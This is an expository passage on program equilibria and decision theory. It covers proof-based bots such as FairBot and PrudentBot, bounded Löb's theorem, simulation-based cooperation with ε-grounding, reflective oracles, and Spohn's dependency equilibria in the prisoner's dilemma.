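We can also find the solution mechanically, using levels numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. The statement □p holds at a level if p holds at every lower level. Level 0 has no lower levels, so □p holds there whatever p is. We work out both programs' moves at level 0, then at level 1, and continue until the moves stop changing. The final moves are what the programs actually do. If a program makes the same move at every level, PA proves that it makes that move.

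Level 0 corresponds to a possibility that PA can't rule out, namely that PA is inconsistent and therefore proves everything. With C for "cooperate" and D for "defect", and the first program's move first, the results are:

| Match | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against FairBot | C, C | C, C | C, C | C, C |
| FairBot against DefectBot | C, D | D, D | D, D | D, D |

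DefectBot always defects. FairBot cooperates with it at level 0, because every □ holds there. At each later level, FairBot cooperates only if its opponent cooperates at all lower levels. DefectBot defects at level 0, so FairBot defects against it from level 1 on. When two FairBots meet, both cooperate at level 0, so both cooperate at level 1 and at every level after that.

Each move depends only on moves at lower levels, so the levels put the moves in an order, which a cyclic graph does not. The levels resemble the unrolled loop of Baier and colleagues, in which each party responds to the other's last move. Two programs that copied only the last move would keep whatever moves they started with, but the rule for □ fixes the starting point.

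### Programs that search for something else

*In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy* describes two variants of FairBot. RaifBot cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent defects. ContrarianBot defects if it can prove that its opponent cooperates, and otherwise cooperates.

| Match | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RaifBot against RaifBot | D, D | D, D | D, D | D, D |
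| ContrarianBot against ContrarianBot | D, D | C, C | C, C | C, C |
| FairBot against RaifBot | C, D | D, C | D, C | D, C |
| FairBot against ContrarianBot | C, D | D, D | D, C | D, C |

Two RaifBots defect against each other, even though RaifBot seems more lenient than FairBot because it cooperates by default. If d and e stand for "the first RaifBot defects" and "the second RaifBot defects", the definitions are d ↔ □e and e ↔ □d. These have the same form as FairBot's, so the same derivation proves that both defect. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection would each be self-fulfilling for a pair of FairBots or a pair of RaifBots, and each pair reaches the outcome that its programs try to prove.

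For two identical ContrarianBots, a and b always have the same value, so the definition becomes a ↔ ¬□a, where ¬ means "not". So a is true exactly when PA can't prove it, like the sentence in Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. If PA proved that ContrarianBot cooperates with itself, ContrarianBot would find the proof and defect, and PA would have proved something false. So if PA is sound, it can't prove that ContrarianBot cooperates with itself, and ContrarianBot therefore does cooperate. In the table, this appears as cooperation at every level except level 0.

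FairBot tries to match ContrarianBot's move, while ContrarianBot tries to do the opposite of FairBot's. If each responded to the other's actual move, the equations would be a = b and b = ¬a, which have no solution. They respond to proofs about those moves instead, and this gives a solution in which FairBot defects and ContrarianBot cooperates. FairBot defects because PA can't prove that ContrarianBot cooperates. FairBot therefore fails to match its opponent, just as no predictor could be right about the contrarian in transparent Newcomb. A proof search always gives the loop an outcome, but only because it can miss true statements.

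### PrudentBot

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, the program that always cooperates, and earns 3. It could defect and earn 5, since CooperateBot would cooperate anyway. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to take the 5 without giving up cooperation with FairBot. PrudentBot cooperates only if it finds two proofs:

- a proof in PA that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot;
- a proof in PA+1 that the opponent defects against DefectBot.

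PA+1 is PA with the extra axiom that PA is consistent. PrudentBot needs this axiom because FairBot defects against DefectBot only when it fails to find a proof in PA that DefectBot cooperates. Proving that FairBot defects therefore requires proving that no such proof exists. An inconsistent PA would contain one, so showing that none exists would also show that PA is consistent, which PA can't prove but PA+1 can. In terms of levels, FairBot defects against DefectBot at every level except level 0, and the extra axiom rules out level 0.

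Against FairBot, the second search succeeds, so PrudentBot's move depends only on the first search. PrudentBot therefore acts as a FairBot would, and the two cooperate. Two PrudentBots cooperate in the same way, because PA+1 proves that PrudentBot defects against DefectBot. Against CooperateBot, the second search fails because CooperateBot cooperates even with DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects. PrudentBot is unexploitable for the same reason FairBot is.

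A program can't get these results by checking only its opponent's move against itself. Barasz and colleagues prove that if a modal agent limited to this check provably cooperates with FairBot, it also cooperates with CooperateBot. Once FairBot provably cooperates with the agent, the agent can't distinguish FairBot from CooperateBot. PrudentBot can, because it also checks how the opponent treats a third program.

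Defecting against a program that cooperates unconditionally can be acceptable, though some people may think it wrong. Barasz and colleagues compare such a program, CooperateBot, to a cold virus that "chooses" not to mutate into something worse. Hardly anyone would feel obliged to return the favor by infecting their friends. But this example relies on our not caring about the virus's interests, and if we did care about them, the payoffs would change.

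PrudentBot isn't the best program against every opponent. TrollBot, for example, cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot, so it cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against FairBot and PrudentBot. More generally, if two modal agents act differently against some modal agent, then a third modal agent cooperates with the first and defects against the second. So no program can do at least as well as every other against all opponents.

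Programs that arrive at cooperation in different ways can still cooperate with each other. Oesterheld shows this for FairBot, a slightly relaxed PrudentBot, a program that searches for a proof of "if I cooperate, so does my opponent", and a program that cooperates with a small probability and otherwise copies its opponent's move. CliqueBot does not cooperate with any of them.

### Searches that stop

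As described so far, FairBot isn't strictly a program. If no proof exists, it searches forever and never defects. A real program has to stop, so Critch studied a version that searches only proofs of at most k characters and defects if it finds none.

The outcome depends on the limit on proof length. Critch and colleagues consider a RaifBot with a limit of 10 characters, playing against DefectBot. That is too short for any proof that DefectBot defects, so RaifBot cooperates and earns nothing. With a limit of a billion characters, RaifBot finds a proof and defects. Two FairBots with very small limits also find no proof, so they defect against each other.

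For larger limits, Critch needed a bounded version of Löb's theorem. Write p(k) for a statement about programs with limit k, and □ₙp for "p has a proof of at most n characters". The theorem says that if the proof system proves □ₙp(k) → p(k) for every k, with n = f(k), then it also proves p(k) for every k above some threshold. It has these conditions:

- The system can describe every computable function, write the number k in roughly log k symbols, and use abbreviations.
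- If a statement has a proof of length n, the system can prove that fact in some length E(n).
- f(k) grows faster than E applied to any fixed multiple of log k.

The last condition ensures that the self-referential argument fits within the limit. The argument is the same for every k except where it mentions k, so its length grows only like log k, while FairBot's limit is k. The argument therefore fits when k is large enough, and two FairBots with that limit cooperate. Critch extended the result to programs with different limits. The extended result covers any two programs that always cooperate when they find a proof that the other cooperates, as long as their searches also allow longer proofs when the opposing program is longer.

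The published proof had a gap. Levine reports that the AI model GPT 5.6 Sol found it in July 2026 while checking a list of open problems, and that Critch then corrected the theorem's hypothesis. Duclaux and colleagues have since proved a bounded Löb theorem for one proof system, PA with added symbols for the two moves, and checked their proof in the proof assistant Lean. Critch had expected E(n) to be roughly proportional to n. Duclaux and colleagues prove a weaker bound, a polynomial of degree 16. This is enough because the argument applies the bound only to proofs much shorter than k. So two FairBots cooperate in this system if they have the same limit and it is large enough. Nobody has calculated how large it must be, and Levine lists this as an open problem.

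Searching all proofs in alphabetical order would take far too long, since the time grows exponentially with the length of the proof. But the theorem doesn't depend on the order of the search. Critch and colleagues point out that if both programs try the proof of mutual cooperation first, they will finish in a fraction of a second.

Duclaux and colleagues also use a symmetry argument to settle the match between FairBot and RaifBot. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere in FairBot's code, including in the statement it tries to prove, gives RaifBot. The same swap turns any proof in their system into another proof of the same length, so the two programs must make opposite moves. Since FairBot is unexploitable, it must defect while RaifBot cooperates, whatever limit they share.

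PrudentBot is harder to turn into a real program. It has to prove that FairBot's search for a proof that DefectBot cooperates will fail, and a proof that a search fails can be longer than the search's own length limit. For example, a program might search for a proof, up to some length, that it defects against itself, then cooperate if it finds one and defect otherwise. If the proof system is sound, the search finds nothing, because finding such a proof would make the program cooperate. The program therefore defects, but any proof of this must be longer than the limit.

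The unbounded PrudentBot avoids the problem by using the stronger system PA+1. A PrudentBot that uses one limit for both searches needs a short proof that PA has no short contradictions, and nobody knows whether such a proof exists. Duclaux and colleagues show that, depending on the answer, this PrudentBot either cooperates with both itself and FairBot or defects against both. Critch had thought the other modal agents would inevitably have bounded versions, but Critch and colleagues were less sure in 2022, and this result suggests that their caution was justified.

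### Does either act cause the other?

Critch imagines two FairBots running on computers in separate rooms and printing their moves at the same time. Neither printout affects the other. By CDT's reasoning, the second program would do better to print "defect", because it would earn 5 instead of 3 without changing the first program's move. Critch replies that this outcome is "logically incoherent", since no program can defect against FairBot while FairBot cooperates with it.

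CDT's claim is about the printed moves, while Critch's is about the programs that produce them. Suppose a technician rewires the second printer so that it prints "defect" whatever the program computes. The first program still prints "cooperate", because its proof is about the second program, not the printer. So intervening on one printed move doesn't change the other, and no causal arrow connects them. But if the technician changes the second program's text before the exchange so that it always defects, the first program finds no proof of cooperation and defects. Each text influences both moves by ordinary causation, and a graph with these arrows has no cycle.

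That graph describes the physical events correctly, but it leaves out that each program's move depends on what is provable about the other's. MIRI's Garrabrant wants to say that, in some sense, each FairBot's cooperation causes the other's. We could draw the arrow in one direction from the first program's point of view and in the opposite direction from the second's, but Garrabrant isn't sure which direction would go with which program, and thinks the loop itself is an important part of the structure.

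*In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy* supports this view by ordering decisions by the flow of information instead of the clock. Given two decisions, neither may be able to depend on the other (as with two players in sealed cells), only one may, or both may (as with two FairBots). Even when one decision can depend on another, the information may not be available. For example, FairBot can't use the fact that ContrarianBot cooperates with it.

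We could try to express the dependence in PA as a proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". The program that searches for this proof cooperates with itself and with FairBot. But in PA, "if x, then y" is true whenever x is false, so a proof of it doesn't show that y depends on x. This causes a problem for DIMCID, a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". Critch and colleagues expected DIMCID to cooperate with CooperateBot, but Duclaux and colleagues proved that, with a large enough limit, it defects against every program. A proof that DIMCID defects would make "I cooperate" provably false, so the conditional would be provable and DIMCID would defect. By Löb's theorem, it therefore does defect, regardless of the opponent's code.

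The other explanation is that a shared proof accounts for both programs' cooperation. Garrabrant also suggests that an abstract proof of cooperation comes causally before either program runs. The derivation for two FairBots fits this, since it proves a and b together instead of proving one first and inferring the other.

Critch and colleagues describe a version with human institutions. Two institutions have inspected each other's rules, and each has a policy of cooperating once it is sure the other will. Their representatives sign a document in which they describe these policies and predict that both institutions will cooperate. Members of each institution read it and conclude that the other will cooperate, so both do, and the prediction is correct even though it is circular. The document is an ordinary common cause of the two acts, although each institution could truthfully say that it cooperated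 because the other was going to.

Two FairBots have no such document. Each computer finds its own proof, and they share the mathematical fact that the proofs exist. As with the logical facts in FDT, the coin-toss test can't tell us whether this fact causes anything. Nor does it completely remove the loop, because it depends on both □b → a and □a → b, which mean that each program cooperates if there is a proof that the other does. If we replace either FairBot with a program that defects whatever it can prove, there is no longer a proof of cooperation for the other to find.

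## Can simulation or chance end the regress?

Two programs that run each other and copy the result start a chain of runs that never ends. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, stops the chain with a biased coin. The result is ε-grounded FairBot, which works like this:

1. With a small probability ε, it cooperates without running anything.
2. Otherwise, it runs the opponent's program against ε-grounded FairBot and copies the move that comes out.

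### Two grounded FairBots

Suppose both players submit this program with ε = 0.01. The first program has a 99% chance of simulating the second, which then has a 99% chance of simulating the first, and so on. The chance that the chain reaches n simulations is 0.99ⁿ, which is about 50% for 69 simulations, 1% for 460 and 0.004% for 1,000. This chance approaches zero as n grows, so the chain ends with probability 1, although no fixed number of simulations is certain to be enough. The average number of simulations is (1 − ε)/ε, which is 99 here and close to 1/ε whenever ε is small.

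The chain can end only with a run that cooperates outright. Each earlier run copies the move of the run it started, all the way back to the original program. The two programs therefore always cooperate, however long the chain is.

Let p and q be the chances that the first and second programs cooperate. Then

p = ε + (1 − ε)q and q = ε + (1 − ε)p.

If ε is 0, both equations become p = q, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both solutions. If ε is above 0, the only solution is p = q = 1, because each pass around the loop shrinks any difference between two candidate solutions, as it did with the two shops' prices.

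Step 1 ends the regress, but the outcome depends on which move the programs make there. If both programs defect with probability ε and otherwise copy each other, they always defect. If one program cooperates in step 1 and the other defects, the first cooperates with probability 1/(2 − ε) and the second slightly less often, so each cooperates about half the time.

### What the coin costs

Against a program that always defects, ε-grounded FairBot cooperates 1% of the time. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, it earns 0.99 on average, and the defector earns 0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.04. The proof-based FairBot earns the full 1 in this match. But the defector's 1.04 is far below the 3 its player could have earned by submitting a cooperative program.

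An opponent might defect only occasionally. Suppose its program cooperates with probability c. The simulation uses fresh random numbers, so it doesn't reveal what the opponent will do this time, but it shows cooperation with the same probability c. So ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with probability g = ε + (1 − ε)c, independently of the opponent's actual move. The opponent's expected payoff is

3cg + 5(1 − c)g + (1 − c)(1 − g).

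With ε = 0.01, this is 3 if the opponent always cooperates, 2.89 if it cooperates 90% of the time, and 1.04 if it never does. Cooperating every time is the best reply as long as ε is at most 1/3, so two of these programs are a program equilibrium. (Oesterheld sets the payoff for lone defection at 4 instead of 5, which raises the limit to 2/3.)

A smaller ε reduces cooperation with defectors but makes the chain longer. With ε = 0.001, the chain averages 999 simulations. In the interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Filan (2026) objected that this seems wasteful, since two proof-based FairBots only need to find one proof. Oesterheld agreed, and suggested that a clever compiler could detect the pattern and work out the result without running the chain.

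The coin also affects which other programs will cooperate with ε-grounded FairBot. PrudentBot checks whether its opponent defects against DefectBot, which ε-grounded FairBot does only 99% of the time. A PrudentBot that requires certainty therefore defects against ε-grounded FairBot, while one that accepts 99% cooperates.

Like the proof-based FairBot, ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot and so forgoes a payoff of 5. Oesterheld told Filan that this isn't obviously a mistake. A player might choose at random among CooperateBot, a second program that cooperates only with programs that cooperate with CooperateBot, a third that checks for cooperation with the second, and so on. A program that exploits CooperateBot would then lose the second program's cooperation. This matters only if such players are common enough. In a tournament, Oesterheld would expect most unconditional cooperators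 to be mistakes and would try to exploit them.

### More players and longer memories

ε-grounded FairBot resembles *tit for tat*, a strategy for a prisoner's dilemma that the same players repeat. Tit for tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. The run that cooperates outright corresponds to round 1, and each run that copies it corresponds to a later round. Oesterheld converted other repeated-game strategies into programs in the same way, but only strategies that look no further back than the opponent's last move.

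A program that simulates more than one opponent may never halt. Suppose that in a three-player game, each run stops with probability ε = 0.01 and otherwise simulates both opponents. Runs then multiply faster than they stop. If h is the probability that the whole process eventually halts, then h = ε + (1 − ε)h², because both simulations have to halt if a run starts them. The smaller solution applies, so h = ε/(1 − ε), or about 1%.

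Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, solve this by making all the branches stop together. Each program receives an endless list of random numbers between 0 and 1, and the position of the first number below ε determines which round the program is in. Suppose ε is 0.01 and the list begins 0.52, 0.31, 0.007. The program is in round 3, and does the following:

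- It runs every program, including itself, on the list without its first number. This puts them all in round 2.
- It runs every program on the list without its first two numbers. This puts them all in round 1, where they act without simulating anything.
- It chooses its own move in the light of everybody's moves in rounds 1 and 2.

A program can now follow strategies that depend on the whole history, such as cooperating until somebody defects and then defecting forever. The average running time is infinite if ε is small, because the programs repeat the same simulations many times, but it becomes finite if they store and reuse the results.

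#### With a shared list

Cooper and colleagues prove that if all the programs receive the same list, the programs can sustain any combination of average payoffs that the game allows, provided that each player gets more than their *minimax* payoff. A player's minimax payoff is what they can still get when everyone else tries to keep it as low as possible. In the prisoner's dilemma it is 1, the payoff for mutual defection. Game theorists call such a result a *folk theorem*. Tennenholtz had proved a similar one for programs that compare source code, but those programs are as fragile as CliqueBot.

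The theorem covers mutual cooperation but also much less attractive outcomes. For example, one player might always cooperate while the other cooperates only 60% of the time, giving them average payoffs of 1.8 and 3.8. The first player accepts 1.8 because any other program would lead to permanent defection and a payoff of about 1. Oesterheld told Filan that he has mixed feelings about folk theorems for this reason. He expects proof-based programs with shared randomness to reach the same range of outcomes, but nobody has published a proof.

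#### With separate lists

If the programs don't share a list of random numbers, each one simulates its opponents with different numbers from those the opponents actually use. It can estimate how often an opponent defects, but it can't predict whether the opponent will defect this time.

Cooper and colleagues show the difficulty with a game of trust. The sender has $3 and can keep it or send it to the receiver, which doubles it to $6. The receiver can then return $4 or keep everything. Suppose the sender's program simulates the receiver's program once and sends the money only if the simulated receiver returns the $4. A receiver who keeps everything with probability q expects

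(1 − q)(2 + 4q) dollars.

The receiver's expected payoff is $2 if it is always fair but $2.25 if it is greedy a quarter of the time. If the sender runs two independent simulations and requires both to be fair, the first factor becomes (1 − q)², and the receiver does best by always being fair. The sender can run two simulations because the receiver's program outputs "fair" without running any of its own.

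Extra simulations don't help in every game. In another example, three pirates share 30 gold pieces. If they all cooperate, each gets 10. If one defects, the defector gets 14 and the others get nothing, unless both of the others hire a lawyer, in which case everyone gets 9. Suppose the first pirate's program defects three quarters of the time. Each of the others detects this in its own simulations at most three quarters of the time, and independently of the other. Both therefore hire a lawyer only 9/16 of the time, and the first pirate averages 10.75 gold pieces. Punishing the first pirate by defecting doesn't deter it either. With a shared list, the other two would see the same simulated defection and could hire the lawyer together.

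Cooper and colleagues prove that without shared randomness, programs that can only simulate their opponents cannot sustain full cooperation among the pirates. Define the depth of a run as the length of the longest chain of simulations it starts. Let t be the greatest depth that the first pirate's program reaches at least three quarters of the time, and suppose this pirate defects whenever it reaches depth t or more. A program can observe this defection only from a greater depth, so to deter it, the second pirate's program must reach depth t + 1 at least three quarters of the time. But the second pirate could also defect at those depths. To deter that defection, the first pirate's program must reach depth t + 2 at least three quarters of the time, which contradicts the choice of t.

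A folk theorem holds without shared randomness in games where each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from everyone's moves, because the players then don't need to coordinate their punishments. Nobody has fully worked out which outcomes simulation can sustain in other games.

### Every game as a repeated game

Abram Demski has proposed that all games are repeated games in *logical time*, or logical order. Suppose a chess player considers moving a bishop, plays out the game in their head, loses, and moves something else. The imagined game comes before the real one in logical order because the real move depends on how the imagined game went. Agents in a one-off prisoner's dilemma can likewise examine similar games that are easier to work out, including the same dilemma between the same agents with less time to think. If they treat these as earlier rounds, they can play tit for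 tat even though the real game happens only once. The apparent loop between their two moves is then a sequence in which each move depends on earlier ones.

ε-grounded FairBot carries out this idea literally. Each simulation is a physical event that finishes before the move that depends on it, so physical order and logical order agree, and a causal graph of the runs has no cycle. When the programs of Cooper and colleagues share a list and use the same ε, the correspondence with a repeated game is exact. Their expected payoffs are ε times the total payoffs in a repeated game that ends with probability ε after each round. Only the last round happens outside a simulation, but a program can't tell which round that is, so it has the same incentives in every round.

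The analogy is much weaker when the programs have separate lists, because each program then simulates its own repeated game. Oesterheld described the simulated histories to Filan as "all complete fiction". For example, in one program's simulations, two players may jointly punish a third, so that program carries out its part. In another program's simulations, everyone may cooperate, so that program cooperates, and the real outcome matches neither history.

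A player in a real repeated game can also defect in round 20, see how the opponent reacts, and adjust afterwards. A program has only one move that counts. It can try to compute what its opponent would do if it defected, but if it is in fact going to cooperate, that defection never happens.

Mutual prediction also can't fully become a sequence, because two agents who try to predict each other are both trying to come later in logical order, and they can't both succeed. The proof about the pirates relies on the same fact. Coming later isn't always an advantage. In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. A driver who predictably goes straight does better than one who waits to predict the other.

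Even where the analogy holds, it doesn't settle what rational agents will do, because the folk theorem allows almost any outcome in a repeated game.

### Reflective oracles

In the theory of computation, an *oracle* is an imaginary device that a program can query during a run, and that answers questions no ordinary program could. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, define an oracle that answers questions about programs that may query the same oracle. Take a program M that always halts and outputs 0 or 1, and a number p between 0 and 1. The query (M, p) asks whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than p. A *reflective* oracle obeys these rules:

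- If the probability is above p, it answers "yes".
- If the probability is below p, it answers "no".
- If the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random, with any chance of "yes".

The last rule deals with programs designed to contradict the oracle. Let L be a program that submits the query (L, 0.5), outputs 0 if the answer is "yes", and outputs 1 if the answer is "no" (which means that L probably outputs 0). If the oracle answers "yes" with probability x, L outputs 1 with probability 1 − x.

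- If x is below 0.5, L probably outputs 1, so the oracle must always answer "yes". But then x is 1.
- If x is above 0.5, L probably outputs 0, so the oracle must always answer "no". But then x is 0.
- If x is 0.5, L outputs 1 with probability exactly 0.5, and the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

Only the last case is consistent. L is like a switch that must be in the opposite position to its own, which is impossible if it can only be on or off. The probabilities have a solution because 0.5 equals 1 − 0.5.

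#### Why such an oracle exists

In the general argument, we look for a fixed point among all possible oracles. We start with a table that lists the oracle's chance of answering "yes" to each query and each program's chance of outputting 1. Each table has a set of acceptable successors, which are new tables that satisfy two rules. For each query, the new chance of "yes" must be 1 if the program's listed chance is above the query's threshold p and 0 if it is below p, and can be anything if they are equal. For each program, we run one step and calculate its new chance of outputting 1 from the listed chances for whatever comes next. A reflective oracle corresponds to a table that is one of its own acceptable successors.

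A version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem for infinitely many numbers guarantees that such a table exists. It requires every table to have at least one acceptable successor, every mixture of two acceptable successors to be acceptable too, and the sets of successors to include their limits. The freedom to randomise makes the mixtures acceptable. For L, the required answer jumps from "always yes" to "always no" as x passes 0.5. Allowing every mixture of the two at 0.5 fills the gap, and the solution is at x = 0.5.

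The theorem doesn't establish that there is only one such oracle. Suppose two programs each query the oracle on whether the other cooperates with probability greater than 0.5, and cooperate if the answer is "yes". Three outcomes are consistent with the rules: both cooperate, both defect, or each cooperates with probability 0.5. Which outcome occurs depends on the reflective oracle used.

#### The link to Nash equilibrium

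An agent can use a reflective oracle to follow CDT. Let u₁ and u₀ be the expected payoffs of acts 1 and 0, computed by intervening on the act and scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The agent writes a program that outputs 1 with probability

(u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2,

and asks the oracle whether this probability is greater than 0.5. It performs act 1 if the answer is "yes" and act 0 if the answer is "no". The payoffs may depend on other agents that choose in the same way.

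Fallenstein and colleagues prove that the choices of such agents form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle answers these queries reflectively. For every Nash equilibrium of the game, there is a reflective oracle that leads the agents to play it.

In *matching pennies*, for example, two players each show heads or tails. The first wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. No pair of definite choices is stable, because the loser would always want to switch. In the only Nash equilibrium, each player shows heads half the time. Agents with a reflective oracle play this equilibrium without randomizing on their own, because the oracle's answers are random.

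In the prisoner's dilemma, these agents defect, as followers of CDT do without an oracle.

A program can also use the oracle to reward cooperation. *Prediction Based Robust Cooperation* discusses NicerBot, which cooperates with a probability ε higher than its opponent's. Two NicerBots must both cooperate with certainty, since they can't each be ε above the other. But NicerBot isn't a best response to itself. If ε is 0.01, an opponent that cooperates 99% of the time still gets certain cooperation, and earns 0.99 × 3 + 0.01 × 5 = 3.02, more than the 3 it would earn by always cooperating. Against ε-grounded FairBot, the same opponent would earn 2.99, because FairBot cooperates slightly less often with it than with a program that always cooperates.

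#### Learning to predict one another

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) applies reflective oracles to a problem that Kalai and Lehrer raised in 1993. Players in a long game can learn to predict each other if each starts by giving some probability to the strategies the others use. But each player's best strategy depends on their beliefs about the others' strategies, so the set of strategies the players consider possible must include the best responses to beliefs about that set. Until recently, game theorists could satisfy this requirement only for small sets.

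Wyeth and colleagues use a reflective oracle to construct a set that contains every computable strategy as well as the best responses. They also show that some reflective oracles are *limit-computable*, which means that an ordinary program can produce guesses that converge on the oracle's probabilities, but there is no way to know how close the guesses are at any point. Players using such an oracle can learn to play nearly best responses to each other even if they don't know the rules of the game.

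All the players must consult the same oracle, which in the paper's words "selects a commonly-known fixed point". This is a strong assumption, because two players in a coordination game who consulted different oracles could each play a strategy from a different equilibrium.

### What replaces exact knowledge

Each of these devices gives a program something less than exact knowledge of the other's actual move:

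| Device | What the program finds out | What selects the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Proof-based FairBot | Whether a proof of cooperation exists | The statement it tries to prove |
| ε-grounded FairBot | The move in a simulation that ends by chance | The move it makes without simulating |
| Repeated play in logical order | The moves in earlier or simpler games | The players' strategies |
| Reflective oracle | Whether a probability is above a threshold | The choice of oracle |

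The limits on the oracle's answers are essential. Wyeth and colleagues point out that a program can estimate a probability to any desired precision by trying different thresholds, but can't determine it exactly. If L could determine that its chance of outputting 1 was exactly 0.5, it could respond by always outputting 1, which would contradict that result.

The two FairBots' own code determines which self-fulfilling outcome occurs. A repeated game and a reflective oracle both leave several outcomes possible, so something else has to determine which one occurs. *In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy* proposes giving any module that predicts other programs a list of acceptable outputs in order of preference. When several predictions would each come true, the module's prediction helps determine which one does, so the module can't simply report what will happen.

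In transparent Newcomb, this choice can determine whether the agent finds the box full or empty. Suppose the predictor forecasts one-boxing outright with probability 0.01. Otherwise it simulates the agent in front of a box that a simulated predictor has filled or left empty, and forecasts whatever the simulated agent does. An agent who copies the prediction then always finds the box full. If the predictor forecast two-boxing outright instead, the same agent would always find the box empty, as with Meacham's stingy predictor.

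For the contrarian, who one-boxes only if the box is empty, the simulations also end. The box is full with probability 1/(2 − 0.01), or about 50.25%, but the forecast is wrong every time, as any forecast about the contrarian must be. A predictor with a reflective oracle is also wrong every time. If it asks whether the contrarian one-boxes more than half the time and fills the box on a "yes", the oracle has to answer at random. The contrarian then one-boxes exactly half the time, which is consistent with the oracle's rules.

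## Can a common cause replace the loop?

Two moves can be correlated without either depending on the other if something else causes both. The common-cause drawing of Newcomb's problem explains the match between choice and forecast this way, without a loop. Spohn extended the idea to games in which two people choose at the same time. Yudkowsky, later with Soares, proposed a version in which the common cause is a mathematical fact about what a computation outputs.

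### Dependency equilibria

In a Nash equilibrium, the players' choices are independent, and each is a best reply to the other. Spohn (2007), in *Dependency Equilibria*, drops the independence. Suppose Ann and Bob are the players, and give every combination of their acts a probability. This joint distribution fixes how likely Bob is to cooperate if Ann cooperates, and how likely he is to cooperate if she defects. The distribution is a *dependency equilibrium* if every act that a player might perform is at least as good as the alternatives, judged by what each act indicates about the other player. For Ann's act A and payoff U, the condition is

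E[U | A = a] ≥ E[U | A = a′]

for every act a with positive probability and every alternative a′. Bob's condition is the same with the roles reversed. This is EDT's formula, applied to both players at once.

Here is a dependency equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0:

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ann cooperates | 2/7 | 1/7 |
| Ann defects | 1/7 | 3/7 |

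When Ann cooperates, Bob cooperates two times in three, so her expected payoff is 2/3 × 3 = 2. When she defects, Bob cooperates one time in four, so her expected payoff is 1/4 × 5 + 3/4 × 1 = 2. Neither act is better, and the same is true for Bob.

Robert Aumann's *correlated equilibrium*, introduced in 1974, already allowed dependence between players. A device draws a combination of acts at random and tells each player only their own part, and no player gains by disobeying. The distribution above is not a correlated equilibrium. If the device tells Ann to cooperate and she defects, Bob still cooperates with probability 2/3, so her expected payoff is 2/3 × 5 + 1/3 × 1 = 3.67 instead of 2. Mutual defection is the only correlated equilibrium in this game. Unlike in a dependency equilibrium, each player holds the other's behavior fixed when considering a different act.

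#### Acts that never happen

Suppose Ann and Bob are certain to cooperate. We can't condition on Ann's defecting, because it has probability zero. Spohn therefore approaches the distribution through a sequence of others in which every combination has some positive probability, and requires the condition to hold in the limit. For a small number ε, let

- both players defect with probability ε;
- each of the two mixed outcomes have probability ε²;
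- both players cooperate the rest of the time.

With ε = 0.01, cooperating is worth just under 3 and defecting about 1.04. As ε shrinks, the values approach 3 and 1, so mutual cooperation with probability 1 is a dependency equilibrium.

This limit rule is permissive because it requires only that *some* suitable sequence exist. If Ann and Bob instead made rare and independent mistakes, Ann would learn nothing about Bob from her own defection, and defecting would be worth nearly 5 to her. So mutual cooperation is an equilibrium only if each player would take their own unexpected defection as a sign that the other is defecting too. The payoffs give no reason to believe this rather than that mistakes are independent.

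Spohn proves that every Nash equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium, so mutual defection qualifies as well. He also proves that a definite pair of acts qualifies whenever it gives both players at least as much as some Nash equilibrium does. In the proof, any deviation is a sign that both players are in the rare case where they play the Nash equilibrium, as in the example with ε.

In the prisoner's dilemma, no dependency equilibrium gives a player less than 1 or more than 3. Defecting always gives a player at least 1. If a player sometimes cooperates, they can expect at most 3 from cooperating, and any other act they sometimes perform must have the same expected value. If a player never cooperates, the other has no reason to cooperate, so both get 1.

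Other games have much worse dependency equilibria. In *Bach or Stravinsky*, two people want to go to a concert together but prefer different composers. Each gets 2 if they meet at the concert they prefer, 1 if they meet at the other, and 0 if they miss each other. In one dependency equilibrium, they always miss each other. Each takes their own choice of concert as a sign that the other person has gone elsewhere, so they expect 0 from both concerts and have no reason to prefer either.

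Spohn found these equilibria messy to calculate, because the conditions lead to quadratic equations even with two players. In a game with two players and two acts each, the distributions that make both acts equally good for both players usually form a curve. *Dependency Equilibria* (Portakal and Windisch, 2024) shows that in the prisoner's dilemma this curve splits into two simpler ones. One of them runs from the distribution where both players are certain to cooperate to the one where both are certain to defect, and the distribution in the table above lies on it.

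To cover acts with probability zero, Portakal and Windisch also allow approximating sequences whose entries are complex numbers instead of probabilities. With this definition, all Nash equilibria still count as dependency equilibria in typical games. But so does the outcome in which one prisoner certainly cooperates and the other certainly defects. Spohn's definition excludes this outcome because the cooperator would do better by defecting, whatever that indicated about the other prisoner's act.

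### Putting the decision into the graph

Spohn thought of dependency equilibria 24 years before publishing the 2007 paper, but put the idea aside because it seemed "of doubtful sense". Bob's act could depend on Ann's if he saw hers before acting, but for Ann's act to depend on Bob's as well would require a causal loop. Economists had rejected a similar theory about two competing firms, in which each firm assumes that its rival's output will respond to its own even though both choose at once, because no such causal dependence exists.

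Spohn's proposal starts from Hans Reichenbach's principle that a correlation between two events may point to a common cause. An ordinary decision model describes the agent's *decision situation* (their beliefs, desires and intentions) but doesn't include it as a variable. A *reflexive* model does include it, so we can ask what caused the decision situation and what it causes besides the act.

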